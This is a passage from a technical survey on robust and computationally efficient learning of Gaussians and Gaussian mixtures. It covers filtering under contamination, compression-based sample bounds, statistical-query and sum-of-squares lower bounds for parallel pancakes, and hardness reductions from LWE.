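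The covariance filter in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* applies the same idea to quadratic polynomials of the data. A covariance is a collection of averages of such polynomials. If a few outliers change one of these averages a lot, they must also inflate that polynomial's variance, which depends on fourth moments. For a Gaussian, the covariance determines the fourth moments, so the algorithm can compare each polynomial's observed variance with its variance under a Gaussian that has the sample covariance. It finds the polynomial with the largest excess variance, deletes samples where that polynomial takes extreme values, and repeats.

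The resulting error is of order ε log(1/ε), or 0.15 at ε = 0.05 before constants. This is larger than the error for the mean by a factor of √log(1/ε), because quadratic polynomials of Gaussian data have heavier tails than linear ones. The first analysis needed d³/ε² samples. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* reduced this to d²/ε², up to logarithms, which matches the requirement for clean data. The computation is heavy because finding the worst polynomial is an eigenvector problem on a d² × d² matrix, which has a million rows at d = 1,000.

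If the mean is also unknown, the algorithm subtracts samples in pairs, which cancels the mean and at most doubles the corrupted fraction. It estimates the covariance from the differences, uses that estimate to rescale the original data, and then estimates the mean. Lai and colleagues reduce covariance estimation to mean estimation in d² dimensions, but measure the error relative to the largest variance in any direction. An estimate with a small error by this measure can still have a large TV error if the Gaussian has much smaller variance in another direction.

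### The logarithm and the power to delete

The filter's error for the mean exceeds the statistical floor by a factor of √log(1/ε). A one-dimensional attack shows where this factor comes from. For a standard Gaussian with ε = 0.05, the adversary removes the largest 5% of the values and puts half of them back at −2.26 and half at 2.04. This moves the mean to −0.11 but leaves the variance at 1, so a test based on variance does not detect the attack. The median moves by only 0.06. The ratio of the mean's shift to the median's grows slowly as ε shrinks, and for the same kind of attack it is about four at ε = 10^(−6).

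The third moment about the mean would expose this attack, because it changes from 0 to −0.23. But checking third moments in d dimensions requires computing about d³ averages, and an adversary can match third moments too. Diakonikolas and colleagues construct a corrupted Gaussian whose true mean differs from 0 by order ε but whose first m moments exactly match those of a standard Gaussian, with m at least of order log^(1/4)(1/ε). They hide it along an unknown direction in d dimensions and make the distribution standard Gaussian in every other direction. The same paper also uses this technique to prove a lower bound for mixtures.

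From this they prove a lower bound for statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which use only approximate averages of functions over the data. Any such algorithm with error O(ε) needs time at least d^(c·log^(1/4)(1/ε)) for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any fixed polynomial in d and 1/ε. Even lowering the exponent of the logarithm in the filter's error below 1/2 takes an SQ algorithm more than polynomial time. A similar bound applies to estimating the covariance. The filter can run on such averages, so its error is essentially the best that a polynomial-time SQ algorithm can achieve.

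The bound applies in the limit of very small ε. At ε = 10^(−6), log^(1/4)(1/ε) is only 1.9, so the theorem barely constrains running times at realistic corruption levels. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches error O(ε) by filtering on moments up to degree about √log(1/ε). The number of samples it needs and its running time both grow as d raised to a power of order √log(1/ε).

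In the one-dimensional attack, the deletions shift the mean and the added points only restore the variance. Huber's adversary cannot delete samples, and the logarithmic loss disappears against it. For this adversary, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the mean with TV error of about 0.71ε, while no method can guarantee less than about 0.5ε. The algorithm's error bound holds even if the adversary inspects the clean samples before adding its own, so the logarithmic loss comes from the power to delete.

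The algorithm examines many perpendicular directions. A clean sample may be extreme along one but is very unlikely to be extreme along several, so the algorithm can detect outliers that are extreme along many directions. This confines the outliers' remaining effect to a subspace of logarithmic dimension, where exhaustive search is feasible. For an unknown covariance, the same paper gives an algorithm that achieves O(ε) error in time polynomial in d but slightly more than polynomial in 1/ε.

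| Method | Adversary | Samples, up to logarithms | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean: Tukey median | adds and deletes | d/ε² | ε | exponential in d |
| Mean: filter | adds and deletes | d/ε² | ε√log(1/ε) | polynomial |
| Mean: filter on higher moments | adds and deletes | d^(O(√log(1/ε))), times a factor depending on ε | ε | of the same form as the sample count |
| Mean: halving the dimension | only adds | d/ε² | ε√log d | polynomial |
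| Mean: many directions at once | only adds | polynomial in d and 1/ε | ε | polynomial |
| Covariance: filter | adds and deletes | d²/ε² | ε log(1/ε) | polynomial |

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) later gave an algorithm for the case where the adversary only adds points. It estimates the mean to error O(ε) with d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, in time almost linear in the size of the data.

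### A small component looks like outliers

The filter relies on a known variance for clean data, and in a mixture the gaps between components add to the variance. Suppose 95% of a population follows a standard Gaussian and the other 5% follows a Gaussian of the same shape centered 10 units away. Even without corruption, the variance along the line between the centers is 5.75. With ε set to 0.05, the filter would delete most of the second component as contamination.

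*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* avoids this problem for spherical components. If every component has variance 1 in every direction, the differences between the k means can raise the variance in at most k − 1 directions, so any excess beyond that must come from outliers. The algorithm uses convex optimisation to reweight the samples, rather than delete them, until their covariance is close to that of the clean mixture.

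If some component is far from the overall mean, the algorithm splits the data along the direction of largest variance and handles each part separately. Earlier methods for clean data required every sample to be assigned correctly at this step, so the separation they needed grew with log d. A robust algorithm can tolerate a few mistakes, so the separation it needs does not depend on d. Once the remaining means are close together, the algorithm tries a grid of candidate means in the k − 1 directions of largest variance, combined with guesses for the weights and variances. It then chooses one candidate by comparing them in pairs against the data.

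For constant k, the output is a k-GMM whose TV distance from the true mixture is at most √ε times a polynomial in k and logarithmic factors. The sample count is polynomial in k, d and 1/ε, and the theorem assumes no minimum separation between components. The running time is polynomial only for fixed k, because the number of candidates grows as a power of d and 1/ε with an exponent of order k².

This approach does not extend to arbitrary covariances, because a component can then add variance in every direction. Bakshi and colleagues describe the general case as the main problem that the 2016 papers left open. The covariance filter doesn't help either, since it is designed for data with the fourth moments of a single Gaussian. Suppose all components are centered at 0, and 5% of the population comes from a component ten times as wide as the rest along some direction. The fourth moment in that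 direction is then about 14 times that of a single Gaussian with the same variance. Outliers would have the same effect, so the filter would delete samples from the wide component.

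## How many samples suffice when computing time is ignored (2017 to 2025)

The covariance filter, a fast method, has trouble with mixtures even though the data contain enough information. Ashtiani, Ben-David and colleagues (2018), in *Nearly tight sample complexity bounds for learning mixtures of Gaussians*, proved that kd²/α² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are necessary and sufficient to estimate the density of any k-GMM to TV accuracy α. They assume nothing about separation, w_min or the size of the parameters. A longer version first posted in 2017, *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussians Mixtures*, also covers corrupted data, with an additional error of a constant times ε.

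According to Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart had already proved a sample bound polynomial in d, k and 1/α. The proof of that bound also used an exponential-time algorithm.

### Encoding a Gaussian in a few samples

When computing time is ignored, an algorithm can test every mixture in a finite list of candidates against the data. No finite list covers all Gaussians, because a mean can lie anywhere and a covariance can have any scale. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore build the list from the samples, which show roughly where the Gaussians are and how wide they are.

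The tool for this is a compression scheme, which uses a decoder, a fixed rule that turns a few points and a string of bits into a distribution. A class of distributions has a (τ, t, m) compression scheme if the following holds for every distribution f in the class and every accuracy α. With high probability, a sample of m points from f contains τ points that the decoder, given the right t bits, turns into a distribution in the class within α of f. The values of τ, t and m may depend on α. Suitable points and bits must exist, but the learner need not be able to identify them.

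Boushehrian and Najafi (2025) illustrate the definition with a one-dimensional Gaussian in *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations*. Among enough samples, one will lie close to μ − σ and another close to μ + σ. The decoder takes their midpoint as the mean and half their distance as the standard deviation. If "close" means within 0.1σ, the chance that 100 samples include both points is about 98%. The resulting Gaussian is within about 0.05 of the true one in TV distance. A learner who doesn't know which two samples to use can try all 4,950 pairs.

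This version uses no bits, but an adversary who can move 5% of the probability can break it by emptying the neighborhood of μ + σ. With a few bits, the points no longer need to be well placed. If a and b are two clean samples a reasonable distance apart, then μ = a + c(b − a) and σ = c′(b − a) for some numbers c and c′, and a few bits record c and c′ accurately enough. Most pairs of clean samples work, so the adversary can't remove them all.

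In d dimensions, the decoder has to reconstruct a center and the d axes of an ellipsoid. Just over d samples are enough to express these as combinations of the samples, but if the samples lie close to a plane, the coefficients can be huge, and rounding them causes large errors. With order d log d samples, the points surround the center well in every direction, so moderate coefficients suffice, and each takes about log(d/α) bits. Each of the d axes needs about d coefficients, so the whole Gaussian takes about d² log(d/α) bits, up to another factor of log d.

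### From one Gaussian to a mixture

One can encode a mixture by encoding each component from its own samples and adding about k log(k/α) bits for the weights. The sample must contain enough points from each component with weight above about α/k. The encoding can omit lighter components because together they change the mixture by at most α.

This learner works even when components overlap, because it tries every possible choice of samples. The encoding of component i exists as long as enough samples came from component i, even if no one can tell which ones. Clustering algorithms need separation because they have to work out which component each sample came from.

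Take three components in 100 dimensions and α = 0.1. The encoding needs about 3 × 100 × 100 = 30,000 coefficients. At log₂(1,000), or about ten bits each, that makes 300,000 bits, leaving out constants and the extra logarithm of d. There are about 10^90,000 bit strings of that length, and each gives a candidate mixture. (The choice of samples multiplies this by a much smaller factor.)

### A tournament between candidates

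The learner now has a list of M candidates, at least one of which is close to the true mixture, and a fresh batch of samples. For each pair of candidates, it takes the region where the density of one exceeds that of the other. It scores each candidate by the largest gap, over all these regions, between the probability the candidate assigns to the region and the fraction of fresh samples that fall in it. It then selects the candidate with the lowest score.

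The winner is at most about three times as far from the data's distribution g as the best candidate on the list. Suppose the best candidate is at TV distance η from g, and every sample fraction is within s of the true probability. Then the best candidate has a score of at most η + s, and so does the winner. On the region that compares these two candidates, their probabilities differ by exactly their TV distance. Both probabilities are within η + s of the same sample fraction, so the two candidates are at most 2η + 2s apart, and the winner is at most 3η + 2s from g.

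The number of candidates M has little effect on the sample count, which depends only on log M. About (log M)/s² fresh samples are enough to estimate all the fractions to within s at once. With M = 10^90,000, log M is about 207,000, so s = 0.1 takes about 21 million samples. The formula kd²/α² gives 3 million because it leaves out the logarithmic factor. Reducing the total error 3η + 2s to 0.1 would take several hundred million samples. The theorem therefore describes how the sample count grows, but its constants are of little use for planning an experiment.

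The method is computationally impractical in any case, because the learner has to decode all 10^90,000 candidates and compare them in pairs. Its running time is exponential in kd², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The proof gives no guidance on which encodings to try first. According to Gupte and colleagues, the known algorithms for general mixtures take time at least of order (d/α)^k.

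### Why fewer samples won't do

A mixture of three Gaussians in 100 dimensions has 15,452 free parameters, or about kd²/2, and one would expect to need about 1/α² clean samples for each. The lower bound makes this intuition rigorous.

For a single Gaussian, one can choose about 2^(cd²) covariance matrices close to the identity, for some constant c, such that any two of the resulting Gaussians are at TV distance at least of order α. A learner with smaller error than that could identify which one produced the data, which requires about d² bits of information. But the Gaussians are so alike that each sample carries only about α² bits, so the learner needs about d²/α² samples. In an equal-weight mixture of k such Gaussians placed far apart, a sample from one component carries no information about the others, and each component receives only about 1/k of the samples, so the learner needs about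 kd²/α² samples.

This lower bound holds even for clean data and unlimited computing time. The upper bound, which holds for corrupted data, is larger only by logarithmic factors, so the corruption the theorem allows increases the number of samples needed by at most those factors.

If every component's axes lie along the coordinate directions, the parameter count drops to about 2kd, and Ashtiani and colleagues prove that kd/α² samples suffice, or 30,000 in the example. Their proof combines d one-dimensional compression schemes, one per coordinate. It remains open whether encoding length and sample count agree like this in general. Boushehrian and Najafi describe a conjecture that every learnable class of distributions has a compression scheme that gives its true sample complexity.

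### How much error the corruption leaves

In *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussians Mixtures*, a robust learner receives independent draws from a distribution g, which need not be a mixture. It outputs a k-GMM whose TV distance from g is at most 9 times the distance from g to the nearest k-GMM, plus α. This is proper density estimation under TV contamination, with an adversary who commits before seeing any samples.

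If the adversary has moved a fraction ε of the probability, the output is within 9ε + α of the corrupted distribution. The corrupted distribution is within ε of the true mixture, so the output is within 10ε + α of the true mixture. This bound is 0.2 when ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, but at ε = 0.1 it exceeds 1 and is trivial.

The factor of 9 comes partly from the encoding and partly from the tournament. The adversary may concentrate on some components, but those that lose more than half of their probability have a total weight of at most 2ε. The encoding leaves these out. For the rest, at least half of the samples are clean, and the encoding can use those. So the list contains a candidate within about 2ε of the true mixture, and therefore within 3ε of the corrupted distribution. The tournament triples the second distance to 9ε. Leaving out only components that are almost entirely corrupted lowers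 the omitted weight to just over ε and allows any factor above 6, but finding the clean points then takes more samples.

An error of at least a constant multiple of ε is unavoidable, even for a single Gaussian, so the theorem's error bound is within a constant factor of the best possible for every d and k.

Parameter recovery has no such guarantee, because of the accuracy floor for overlapping components. With three components, known covariances and ε = 0.01, that floor is of order ε^(1/5), or about 0.4, so the tournament can return a mixture whose means are off by that much.

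### Adversaries who see the sample first

The random-subsample argument of Blanc and Valiant extends the theorem to strong contamination, but the general bound on the sample size is very large. The sample from which the subsample is drawn has size of order n⁴(log D)², where D is the number of values to which the adversary can change a given data point. With n = 3 million, n⁴ is about 8 × 10^25. If each data point has 100 coordinates stored at 32 bits each, (log D)² multiplies this by about 5 million.

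For Gaussian mixtures, much of this looks avoidable. An adversary who alters a fraction ε of the samples changes the fraction that falls in any region by at most ε, whether or not they saw the samples first, so the tournament's guarantee still holds. Only the list of candidates is in doubt, because the proof builds it from independent samples.

For other tasks, seeing the sample helps the adversary. Blanc and Valiant consider a distribution that is uniform on an unknown subset of m possible values. The task is to estimate the size of the subset, and the adversary can only delete samples. If the adversary commits before seeing the sample, about √m samples are enough, because smaller subsets produce more repeated values. An adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats, and the task then takes about m samples. For a million possible values, this raises the number of samples needed from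 thousands to around a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that the gap can be infinite for a contrived class of distributions. Each distribution puts most of its probability on a fixed point, spreads a small part evenly over a finite set of integers, and puts a much smaller part on a pointer, a value that identifies the set. On clean data, a learner only needs to draw samples until the pointer appears.

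Suppose the adversary can only add points. After seeing the sample, they can pick a much smaller set that contains all the integers drawn, and add its pointer. The data now fit both sets. An adversary who must choose the false set in advance can't do this, because some of the integers will soon fall outside it. Lechner and colleagues prove that no number of samples guarantees an error within any fixed multiple of the corrupted fraction if the adversary sees the sample, although the class is learnable if the adversary commits first.

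This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's result because their larger sample grows with log D, and here there are infinitely many integers to choose from. Lechner and colleagues conclude that some dependence on the number of possible values is unavoidable. If the adversary can only delete points, D is 2 (keep or delete), and Blanc and Valiant's bound doesn't depend on the number of possible values. Their result also implies that when the data have finite precision, hiding a dataset from an attacker reduces the required sample size at most polynomially.

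### Small errors in every sample

Measurement error usually alters every sample slightly. TV contamination models this poorly because it counts every altered sample as lost. Boushehrian and Najafi adapt compression schemes to handle independent noise, such as Gaussian noise of variance σ², added to every coordinate of every sample.

The decoder uses only τ samples, so only those need cleaning. Extra bits record the approximate noise in each coordinate of these samples, and the decoder subtracts it. This requires about dτ/α² more samples, up to logarithmic factors. For a k-GMM, τ is about kd, so the number of added samples is again of order kd²/α².

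That is enough to learn the distribution of the noisy data. Recovering the clean distribution is harder and sometimes impossible, and the error can grow exponentially with the noise variance. Suppose the clean distribution is a Gaussian on the line with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 0.0001, and the noise has standard deviation 1. Ten thousand samples locate the mean to within about 0.01, or 100 times the clean standard deviation, so the estimate will probably have a TV error close to 1. More samples would help with this Gaussian, but any fixed number of samples is too few if the clean standard deviation is small enough. Boushehrian and Najafi therefore require a lower limit on the variance.

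They also treat an adversary who sees the data and alters at most s samples, by at most a fixed amount in each coordinate. Their method divides the samples into 2s + 1 groups, so that at least s + 1 groups contain no altered sample. It learns a distribution from each group and returns one that agrees with a majority of the others. For k-GMMs with a lower limit on the variance, this takes about skd²/α² + ds²/α² samples, a number that depends only logarithmically on the size of the alterations.

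With s = 10 and the same three components in 100 dimensions, the formula gives 31 million samples. Here s is the number of altered samples, not the fraction, so the theorem requires about 3 million other samples for each altered one. It therefore does not cover an adversary who controls even one sample in a million.

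## Evidence that fast algorithms need far more samples (2017 to 2026)

The compression-based learner needs few samples, roughly in proportion to kd², but takes far too long to run. Known algorithms that run in polynomial time for each fixed k need many more samples, typically d^O(k). With d = 100 and k = 5, kd² is 50,000 and d^k is ten billion. Nobody can yet prove that this gap has to exist, because a proof would also show that P differs from NP. The evidence comes from theorems that rule out whole families of algorithms, and from reductions showing that a fast learner would also solve problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

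### Parallel pancakes

Most of this evidence uses one kind of mixture, known as parallel pancakes. The version by Diakonikolas and colleagues starts from a few points on a line, chosen so that their low-order moments match those of a Gaussian.

The distribution with weight 2/3 at 0 and 1/6 at each of ±√3 has second moment 1, fourth moment 3 and all odd moments 0, so its first five moments match those of a standard Gaussian. Its sixth moment is 9 instead of 15. For any k, Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a classical rule for computing Gaussian averages from a few points, gives k points and weights that match the first 2k − 1 moments. The points are the roots of a Hermite polynomial.

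The next step turns the points into narrow Gaussians by shrinking them slightly toward 0 and adding independent Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation δ. If the shrinking exactly offsets the added variance, the same operation turns a standard Gaussian variable into another standard Gaussian, so the moments still match. With δ = 0.1, the three points become three narrow Gaussians centered at 0 and ±1.72. Neighboring centers are 17 standard deviations apart, so the Gaussians hardly overlap, and their mixture is at TV distance more than 0.6 from a standard Gaussian.

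The last step is to hide this mixture in d dimensions along a random unit vector v. Each sample's coordinate along v comes from the one-dimensional mixture, and its coordinates in all perpendicular directions are standard Gaussian. The result is a k-GMM whose components share one covariance, with variance δ² along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The components form a stack of thin parallel slabs. Brubaker and Vempala studied such stacks in 2008 and found a fast algorithm for two slabs.

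A learner who knows v can project the data onto it and see the slabs with a few dozen samples. One who doesn't know v can run a tournament over a fine grid of directions, which takes time exponential in d but only about d samples. (For the family in their proof, Diakonikolas and colleagues put the requirement at only k log d.)

The only difficulty here is finding v. The components barely overlap, so this is not a case where heavy overlap can make parameter recovery require exponentially many samples, and no adversary has corrupted the data.

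### Why averages reveal so little

Suppose a learner projects the data onto a wrong direction whose angle to v has cosine t. The projection is t times the coordinate along v plus √(1 − t²) times a Gaussian coordinate. This multiplies the r-th Hermite moment by t^r. Since the first 2k − 1 moments match, the first remaining difference is of order t^(2k).

In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine between v and a random direction is typically about 0.01. For the three slabs above, the sixth Hermite moment is off by about 5.8 along v, but only by about 6 × 10^(−12) along a random direction. Because its value for a single sample fluctuates by about 27, detecting the difference takes about 20 samples along v and more than 10^25 along a random direction.

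High-dimensional space also has a great many directions to check, and many of them are nearly orthogonal, so checking one gives almost no information about the others. For any constant c between 0 and 1/2, there are 2^(Ω(d^c)) unit vectors whose pairwise cosines are all at most d^(c − 1/2). In a million dimensions, at least 10^97 directions have pairwise cosines of at most 0.03.

The statistical query (SQ) model makes it possible to turn this into a theorem. In the definition used in *On Learning Parallel Pancakes with Mostly Uniform Weights* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025), an SQ algorithm submits a function f with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and receives a number within τ of the true average of f. It never sees a sample. Averaging f over about 1/τ² samples would give such an answer, so smaller tolerances correspond to larger samples. The model covers methods based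 on moments, tensors and eigenvectors, and local search methods such as expectation–maximisation. In 2017, every known algorithm with a useful guarantee for this problem was an SQ algorithm or easy to convert into one.

In *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024) describe the obstacle using an oracle that returns the average of f under a standard Gaussian whenever the true average is within τ of it. That answer rules out only the directions v for which the two averages would differ by more than τ.

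A short calculation shows how few directions one query can exclude. Write the density of the mixture hidden along v as φ(1 + u_v), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Hiding the mixture along v changes the average of f by the Gaussian average of f·u_v. For two directions with cosine t, the Gaussian average of u_v·u_v′ is a sum of powers of t that starts at t^(2k). The functions u_v are therefore almost uncorrelated, and a single bounded f can't correlate with many of them. If f rises by more than τ for s of the directions, adding up these changes and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

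τ² ≤ χ²/s + ρ,

where χ² is the Gaussian average of u_v² and ρ is the largest Gaussian average of u_v·u_v′ for two different directions. The same bound applies to the directions for which f falls by more than τ.

For the three slabs with δ = 0.1, χ² is about 3.9. With cosines of at most 0.03, ρ is about 3 × 10^(−11). A query with tolerance 10^(−5), which would take about ten billion samples to answer, can exclude only about 10^11 of the 10^97 directions, so an algorithm limited to such queries needs more than 10^85 queries. Exhaustive search needs only on the order of a million samples here.

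An SQ algorithm can avoid this only if τ² is about as small as ρ. Cosines are typically about 1/√d, so ρ is roughly d^(−k), and answering such a query takes roughly d^k samples.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove the general theorem for d at least polynomial in k. Any SQ algorithm that learns every k-GMM to constant accuracy must make 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or use a tolerance of d^(−Ω(k)). Either way, simulating the queries with samples takes at least d^Ω(k) time. The theorem applies even to improper density estimation. It doesn't bound the number of samples alone, because an SQ algorithm can search exhaustively over directions, using exponentially many queries with a coarse tolerance.

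The bound holds on clean data, so general mixtures are hard for SQ algorithms even without corruption. Bakshi and colleagues' robust algorithm uses d^O(k) samples, with the same kind of exponent as the bound.

Some of the slabs have very small weights. A Gaussian's high moments depend on rare, extreme values, so a mixture that matches many of them needs light components far from the center. The 2025 paper on pancakes describes weights as small as 2^(−k), and the exact quadrature weights can be smaller still. For k = 10, the two outermost slabs have weights of about 0.000004 each, so a sample of 100,000 points often contains no points from either. If all weights are equal, the corresponding SQ lower bound is only d^(Ω(log k)).

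### Convex programs and threshold tests

SQ algorithms don't obviously include the sum-of-squares (SoS) method, which much of the later work on robust mixtures uses. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound for SoS in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*. Non-Gaussian component analysis is the general problem of finding a hidden direction along which otherwise Gaussian data are not Gaussian.

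The SoS program treats the d coordinates of v as unknowns. It requires each coordinate to be ±1/√d and the samples' projections onto v to have roughly the same Hermite moments as the hidden one-dimensional distribution. Solving these equations exactly is hard, so the degree-D version looks for numbers that could be the averages of all products of up to D unknowns over some collection of solutions. It checks that these numbers satisfy the equations on average and that every squared polynomial has a nonnegative average.

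If the data are purely Gaussian, no direction satisfies the original equations, and the program should detect this by finding that no such numbers exist. The theorem shows that, for any small constant c, the numbers exist with high probability when there are fewer than d^(k(1−c)) samples, so the program can't distinguish Gaussian data from k pancakes. This holds for every degree D well below √(log d/log log d).

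A degree-D program has about d^D variables, so it runs in polynomial time only if D is constant. The theorem rules out every constant degree, but only for large d, since √(log d/log log d) is barely above 2 even at d = 1,000,000.

The exponent is nearly the best possible, because with about d^k samples one can estimate the moments of degree 2k, arrange them in a large matrix and find v from its eigenvectors. Even for two components that share an unknown covariance, some slow method needs only about d samples, while SoS programs in this range of degrees need nearly d². In 10,000 dimensions, that is 10^4 samples compared with nearly 10^8, up to constants.

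Another family of tests computes a polynomial of all the data and compares it with a threshold. Before 2025, lower bounds covered such tests only when the polynomial's average differed between the two cases by a large multiple of its standard deviation. But a few rare samples can make the standard deviation very large while the polynomial's sign still separates the two cases almost perfectly.

*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction. The proof replaces Gaussian samples with pancake samples one at a time and bounds the effect of each replacement on a smoothed version of the test. The old and new samples differ only along v, so the proof expands the test as a power series in that coordinate. The terms up to the last matched moment cancel, and the later ones are small because a low-degree polynomial rarely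 varies much along a random direction.

With fewer than d^(k(1−c)/2) samples, any test based on a polynomial whose degree is below a small power of d accepts Gaussian data and pancakes with probabilities that differ by at most 0.11. A polynomial of degree D in n samples has about (nd)^D coefficients, so tests that use higher-degree polynomials would generally take exponential time to evaluate.

The exponent is half the one for SoS, and in general it can't be improved, because there is a distribution with m matched moments for which a threshold test of degree about log d needs only about d^(m/4) samples. The SQ bound and the older polynomial bounds would require about d^(m/2). It remains open whether threshold tests have this advantage for pancakes of moderate thickness.

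| Method | Samples for k pancakes | What the lower bound leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search over directions | about d suffice | no lower bound here; time is exponential in d |
| SQ algorithms | d^Ω(k) needed | more than 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries |
| SoS programs | d^(k(1−c)) needed | degrees of order √(log d/log log d) and above |
| Polynomial threshold tests | d^(k(1−c)/2) needed | degrees above a small power of d |
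| Eigenvectors of a moment matrix | about d^k suffice | no lower bound here; time is polynomial for fixed k |

### What an adversary adds

Corruption can make an easier mixture as hard as the worst case. Buhai and Steurer (2023), in *Beyond Parallel Pancakes*, show that a mixture of well-separated components with a common covariance can be this hard only if some weights are exponentially small in k. They also point out that outliers can supply these light components when the mixture lacks them. For large k, it is enough for outliers to make up a 1/k^100 fraction of the samples.

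The outer four of the ten slabs from the quadrature rule have a combined weight of about 0.0015. If they are removed, six slabs remain, and the smallest weight is about 0.019. An adversary with ε = 0.002 can put the outer slabs back. The data then match the first 19 moments of a standard Gaussian, and the lower bounds apply with k = 10 instead of k = 6. A guarantee that no true component has very small weight therefore helps little when the learner must tolerate outliers.

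For a single Gaussian, corruption can create a gap in sample size between fast and slow methods that doesn't exist with clean data. Consider estimating the variance in every direction to within a factor of 2. With clean data, the ordinary sample covariance does this with about d samples. With corrupted data, a slow robust method still needs only about d, but Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a fast SQ algorithm needs nearly d² if a fraction ε of order 1/log d is corrupted. Known fast algorithms use about d².

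The hard example is again a one-dimensional mixture hidden along v. With ε = 0.01, let the clean data have variance 0.2 along v, and let the outliers form two groups of variance 1 centered at ±8.9. Together they have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, so the first three moments match those of a standard Gaussian. No estimate is within a factor of 2 of both 0.2 and 1, so an algorithm that succeeds must find a difference in the fourth moments. (This task is easier than estimating a covariance to small TV error, which takes about d² samples even on clean data.)

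### Slabs with no thickness

None of these theorems covers every polynomial-time algorithm, and infinitely thin slabs show that the difference matters.

Suppose the slabs have zero thickness and are evenly spaced, with one through the origin. Dividing a sample's coordinate along v by the spacing then gives an integer. Any d + 1 samples in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and the learner can calculate its coefficients. The unknown integers satisfy the same relation. The LLL algorithm, a 1982 method for finding short vectors in lattices, can recover these integers if the data have enough digits of precision. The learner can then find v by solving linear equations.

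Two papers from 2022 use LLL to solve the problem for a broader class of infinitely thin slabs. Their algorithms run in polynomial time and use only about d samples, however many moments match. The SQ bound still applies to these slabs. The original proof gave no useful bound as the thickness shrank, because χ² grows without limit, but the proof in the 2024 paper on SQ lower bounds requires only that the moments match. The SQ theorem therefore rules out fast SQ algorithms for a problem that LLL-based algorithms, which fall outside the SQ model, solve quickly. According to the 2024 paper, SoS programs and low-degree polynomial tests share this limitation.

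LLL uses the exact digits of individual samples, which approximate averages don't preserve. Because it relies on these digits, it fails if the slabs have even a little thickness. Buhai and Steurer expect such methods to work only when the variance along v is tiny. Outliers are also a problem, because the linear relation is useful only if all d + 1 samples are clean. With ε = 0.01, randomly chosen samples are all clean with probability 0.36 at d = 100 and about 10^(−44) at d = 10,000.

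LLL therefore isn't evidence against the hardness of slabs with moderate thickness. But the theorems about restricted families of algorithms don't rule out another algorithm that differs from averaging as much as LLL does and also tolerates noise. Cryptographic reductions address this possibility because they apply to every algorithm.

### From noisy equations to pancakes

Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of finding a secret vector s from linear equations with small errors. The vector s has ℓ integer entries modulo some number q, and each sample consists of a random vector a and the value of a·s plus a small random error, modulo q. Gaussian elimination would find s easily if there were no errors, but all known attacks on LWE are slow for suitable parameters, and designers of encryption systems rely on this.

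Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replace the integer vectors with Gaussian ones. Each sample is a Gaussian vector y in d dimensions together with

z = γ(y·w) + error, modulo 1,

where w is a secret unit vector. If one keeps only samples with z close to 0, γ(y·w) must be close to an integer. The remaining vectors y therefore lie in parallel slabs perpendicular to w, about 1/γ apart. The size of the error determines their thickness. An error of zero gives the infinitely thin slabs, and Bruna and colleagues use LLL to solve that case of their problem.

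These evenly spaced pancakes match any fixed number of moments very closely, but not exactly. For very thin slabs one standard deviation apart, with weights proportional to the Gaussian density at their centers, the variance differs from 1 by only about 2 × 10^(−7). At half that spacing, the difference is about 10^(−32). The difference shrinks exponentially in γ².

Bruna and colleagues prove that if γ is at least 2√d, any efficient algorithm for this problem gives an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems such as approximating the shortest vector. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some given vectors. The reduction is from the worst case, so an algorithm for random pancakes would give one that works on every lattice. The proof starts with wide random samples from the lattice and repeatedly narrows them with a quantum procedure. Each round loses a factor of √d in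 width, and γ must be large enough to make up for this.

A good density estimate for the pancakes would show that the data are not Gaussian, so density estimation is at least as hard as detecting the pancakes. The number of slabs with non-negligible weight grows with γ. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the density of mixtures with about √d components unless the underlying lattice problems have fast quantum algorithms.

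### Fewer components from sparse secrets

Gupte and colleagues lower this number by reducing ordinary LWE directly to the continuous problem, without using a quantum computer. They add a little Gaussian noise to make the errors and the vectors continuous. They then replace each coordinate, which is uniform over one period, with a Gaussian number with the same remainder, and finally rescale and rotate the secret.

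The number of slabs is roughly proportional to the length of the LWE secret, because a·s wraps around the modulus more often when s is long. Gupte and colleagues therefore use secrets of length √r, with only r nonzero entries, each 1 or −1. Such a secret must contain enough randomness to hide the original secret, which requires r·log₂(d/r) to be well above ℓ·log₂ q. When d is much larger than ℓ, a few nonzero entries are enough. The reduction increases the errors only by a factor of order √r, so the slabs stay thin.

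How small r can be depends on how hard one assumes LWE to be. If no attack runs in time 2^(ℓ^δ), where δ is a constant below 1, Gupte and colleagues can take ℓ to be about (log d)^(1/δ). Then 2^(ℓ^δ) is about d, so a learner that runs in time polynomial in d would give an attack faster than the assumption allows.

| Assumption | Samples available to the learner | Components for which polynomial time is ruled out |
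|---|---|---|
| Worst-case lattice problems have no fast quantum algorithm (Bruna and colleagues) | polynomial in d | about √d |
| LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm | polynomial in d | d^c, for any constant c > 0 |
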